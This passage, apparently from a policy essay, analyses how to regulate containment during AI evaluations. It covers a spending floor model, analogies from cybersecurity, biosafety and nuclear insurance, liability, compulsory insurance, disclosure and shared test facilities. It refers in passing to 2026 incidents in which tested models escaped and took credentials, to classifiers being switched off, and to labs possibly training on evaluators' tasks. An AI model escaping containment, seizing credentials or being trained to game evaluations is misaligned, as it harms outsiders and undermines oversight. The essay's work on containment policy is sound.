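If τ is really $5 million, the floor makes the lab spend $8 million more than is ideal but still lowers the total from $28 million to $24 million. If τ is $30 million, the floor is below the ideal budget but still cuts the total from $100 million to $69 million, because the lab would otherwise spend nothing. The floor helps whenever τ is between about $4 million and $88 million. Controls are so effective below that range that the lab does fairly well without the floor, and they achieve too little above it to be worth $23 million.

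Overestimating the expected loss, or underestimating the share of it that labs bear, matters more. With τ at $10 million, the floor does harm if the expected loss is less than about $26 million. The floor is also nearly useless if labs bear most of the loss. For a lab bearing 79%, the low estimate of OpenAI's share in 2026, the floor would save only $0.3 million if τ is $10 million, and would cost an extra $4 million if τ is $5 million.

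The example also leaves out waste. The formula assumes that the lab spends every dollar on the best available control, but a lab that only wants to satisfy a regulator won't choose so carefully. If τ is $10 million, the floor makes matters worse unless at least $13.4 million of the $23 million buys real protection.

The example also doesn't account for tests that move elsewhere, perhaps to another country or to a contractor the law doesn't cover. If more than about 18% of the risk moved to places with no extra containment, the total would be higher than without the floor. Many small firms also couldn't pay $23 million.

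### Evidence from other fields

Breach-notification laws, which make companies tell people when their data leaks, are among the best-studied rules in computer security. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft reports from 2002 to 2009 across US states, which adopted these laws in different years. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier draft, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

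*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the effectiveness of data breach notification laws as "far from settled". According to a newer study covered in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, the laws vary too much in whom a firm must notify and who can enforce them to be treated as one policy. Notices about escaped models might achieve more than notices to consumers, because a company whose credentials a model has taken can replace them the same day, while a consumer can do little beyond watching a bank account.

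The payment card industry requires shops to maintain a long list of security controls. The American retailer Target obtained its certificate of compliance in September 2013, and within three months intruders had stolen 40 million card numbers. Target's security tools had raised alerts, but staff didn't act on them. Many organizations also fall out of compliance between inspections. Verizon found in 2019 that only 27.9% were still fully compliant at an interim check.

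Verizon reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant when it was breached. This may mean that the controls work, but investigators also look harder for a lapse when they know about a breach.

The first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the North American power grid covered only the assets that companies themselves identified as critical. In a 2009 survey by NERC, the body that writes the standards, only 29% of the companies that owned or operated power plants had identified even one critical asset. NERC later introduced fixed criteria. A lab that could decide which of its evaluations counted as dangerous would face the same temptation to list too few.

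Biosafety levels are a better model for AI testing because they depend on both the organism and what the laboratory plans to do with it. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must also report possible releases, even if nobody falls ill. From 2004 to 2010, they reported 639 releases and 11 infections. These figures don't show how many infections the biosafety levels prevented, because no comparable laboratories operated without them. AI labs lack similar figures for their own near misses.

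Even very secure laboratories can fail. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains, and the outbreak cost about £147 million. A research institute and a vaccine maker shared the drains. For years, they and the government had discussed replacing the old pipes, but nobody had provided the money.

American nuclear plants have to carry $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident caused more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country would owe up to about $166 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry founded an institute that inspects and grades plants, and the owners' mutual insurer considers these grades when it sets premiums. But the law limits what owners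 pay, so the public bears any loss above the cap. A strict government regulator also oversees the plants, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety record is due to insurance.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a lab would pay for the harm its models did even if it had taken reasonable care. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston is one of its main defenders. Porcaro, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would put AI in the same legal category as blasting. In theory, strict liability makes a minimum unnecessary, because a lab that had to pay for all the harm would choose the $23 million budget on its own, and no regulator would need to know τ.

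The law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Victims would then have to prove negligence, which is difficult while people still disagree about what precautions are reasonable. Proving negligence should get easier over time. Calo told AFP that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but the next company won't be able to. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* cites OpenAI's deliberate decision to switch off its classifiers as a sign of negligence, although the evaluation would have measured much less with them on.

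Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability but would make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, a jury could find the lab negligent without further evidence. He warns that product liability doesn't cover a model that escapes from an internal test. An EU directive that applies from December 2026 probably has the same gap, because it covers defective commercial software.

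Because liability discourages labs from looking for their own accidents, Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a lab that fails to investigate or disclose an incident. Suppose an escape does $9 million of harm and the victims have a one-in-three chance of tracing it to the lab. A lab that discloses the escape pays $9 million, while one that keeps quiet expects to pay $3 million. Disclosure would be cheaper only if damages for undisclosed incidents were more than three times the harm. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes to liability would be enough and concludes that governments also need to require precautions in advance.

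Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, considered a tax to make up for the harm that nobody sues over. He favored relying on liability as much as possible, because a court only has to measure harm that has happened, while a tax authority has to estimate expected harm. For AI evaluations, expected harm would be about as hard to estimate as a spending floor would be to set.

### Compulsory insurance

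Insurance would help victims of labs that can't pay. It can also give a lab a reason to spend more, if the insurer can tell good containment from bad. In the example with τ at $10 million, outsiders' expected loss is $30 million when the lab spends $9 million on containment, and $7.5 million when it spends $23 million. An insurer that charged those amounts would cut the premium by $22.5 million if the lab spent the extra $14 million. If the insurer charged every lab the same premium, the lab's only gain from the extra spending would be a lower risk to itself.

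*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers reduce harm most when an accident would be catastrophic and fall on outsiders, because ordinary market pressure is weak there. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout proposes a narrow mandate that covers catastrophic risks at a few major developers, ideally through a mutual insurer that the developers own together. The law would stop a lab from insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

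A mutual insurer would be harder to run for AI labs than for nuclear plants. Labs compete directly for customers, so they would be reluctant to let an insurer owned by their rivals inspect their research networks. Independent inspectors who kept the details from the other labs could reduce this problem.

Ordinary insurers have been moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard exclusions that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies (Fenwick, *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*). Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers are now applying to use them. Regulators have approved over 80% of requests to exclude AI damage, according to Allen's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Allen wants the government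 to help build a working insurance market and cites compulsory insurance for oil tankers as a precedent.

EconoFact attributes the insurers' caution partly to a lack of reliable data on AI incidents, which is also why labs struggle to set a budget. In 2025, Semafor reported that OpenAI might have up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though the figure was disputed. That is 25 times the estimated $12 million of harm to outsiders in 2026, but only 3% of the cost of a $10 billion accident. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. If a law required $10 billion of cover today, labs might be unable to buy it, and would then have to stop testing unless they or the government supplied the money.

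### Disclosure and industry standards

Disclosure is the cheapest alternative, and current state laws mostly rely on it. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that large developers publish a risk report at least every six months and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But its definition of such incidents closely follows California's, so most of the 2026 break-ins would probably not count. Anthropic does not consider transparency sufficient for advanced AI and also wants outside evaluators to examine the most capable models.

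Labs could also agree on standards among themselves, probably faster than a legislature could pass a law. They have a common interest in doing so, because one disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation. Chemical companies had the same interest after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Their American trade association adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. The code had no real penalties at the time, and Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members' emissions had improved more slowly than those of non-members.

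The nuclear industry's institute has more influence because an insurer and a regulator back it. Courts could play a similar role for AI labs. Ramakrishnan suggests that lawmakers consider making a lab pay extra damages if it causes a catastrophe without using a precaution that a comparable lab already had. Whenever one lab adopted a good control, the others would have a financial reason to follow.

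### Should compliance protect a lab from lawsuits?

Labs might accept a minimum more readily if meeting it protected them in court. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that because courts make mistakes, the fear of an unpredictable verdict can discourage activities that benefit the public. They conclude that complying with a safety standard should sometimes rule out liability altogether and sometimes only reduce the penalty. AI evaluations benefit the public, so the argument applies to them.

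Anthropic's proposal nevertheless rejects immunity for companies that comply, and the growth of AI capabilities supports that choice. Suppose the expected loss has risen to $1 billion and τ to $50 million, but the legal minimum is still $23 million. A lab that is liable for all the harm would spend $150 million, for a total cost of $200 million. With immunity, the lab would bear only its own quarter of the loss and spend about $80 million, for a total cost of $280 million. Reducing penalties for labs that comply would be safer than immunity, but only if the regulator keeps the minimum up to date.

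### The burden on independent evaluators

A minimum would be hardest on independent evaluators. At OpenAI's second-quarter rate of spending, $23 million is about 0.03% of its annual costs, but a nonprofit with a budget of $10 million couldn't pay it. If such groups closed, labs would do more of their own evaluations or depend even more on a few large contractors like Irregular.

But exempting evaluators would leave a large gap. Irregular and AISI ran many of the tests that failed in 2026, and a model with its refusals switched off is no safer on a small firm's machines than on a large lab's.

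Lawmakers could instead base the minimum on how dangerous the test is. Anthropic proposes that outside testers who have access to models with reduced safeguards should have security in proportion to that access and to the damage a failure could do. An evaluator who only reads a lab's safety documents would need very little containment, while one who lets a new model attack simulated networks would need as much as the lab itself.

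The lab could provide the environment for those dangerous tests and let evaluators connect to it. This would cost the evaluator little, but the lab might see the tasks in advance, train its models on them or withdraw access after an unwelcome result.

A shared public test facility would leave evaluators more independent. If 20 evaluators each spent $5 million a year on containment, they would spend $100 million in total. A shared facility with a budget of $25 million would cost $1.25 million per evaluator and could afford better monitoring than any evaluator could alone. OpenAI takes in $25 million about every eight hours, so the large labs could easily pay for the facility through a common fund. Anthropic supports pooled or government funding for evaluators, and suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to labs in important cases so that labs can't shop for a lenient one.

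Sharing a facility brings back some of the risks labs took with Irregular. One flaw could affect every evaluator, and a queue before a major release could lead to rushed work. The facility would need separate networks and credentials for each evaluation, and a single owner with the money and the duty to make repairs, which the drains at Pirbright did not have.

A lab might also turn away an evaluator it dislikes by claiming that the evaluator's security falls below the minimum. To prevent this, the law could require labs to accept any evaluator who works in an approved facility.
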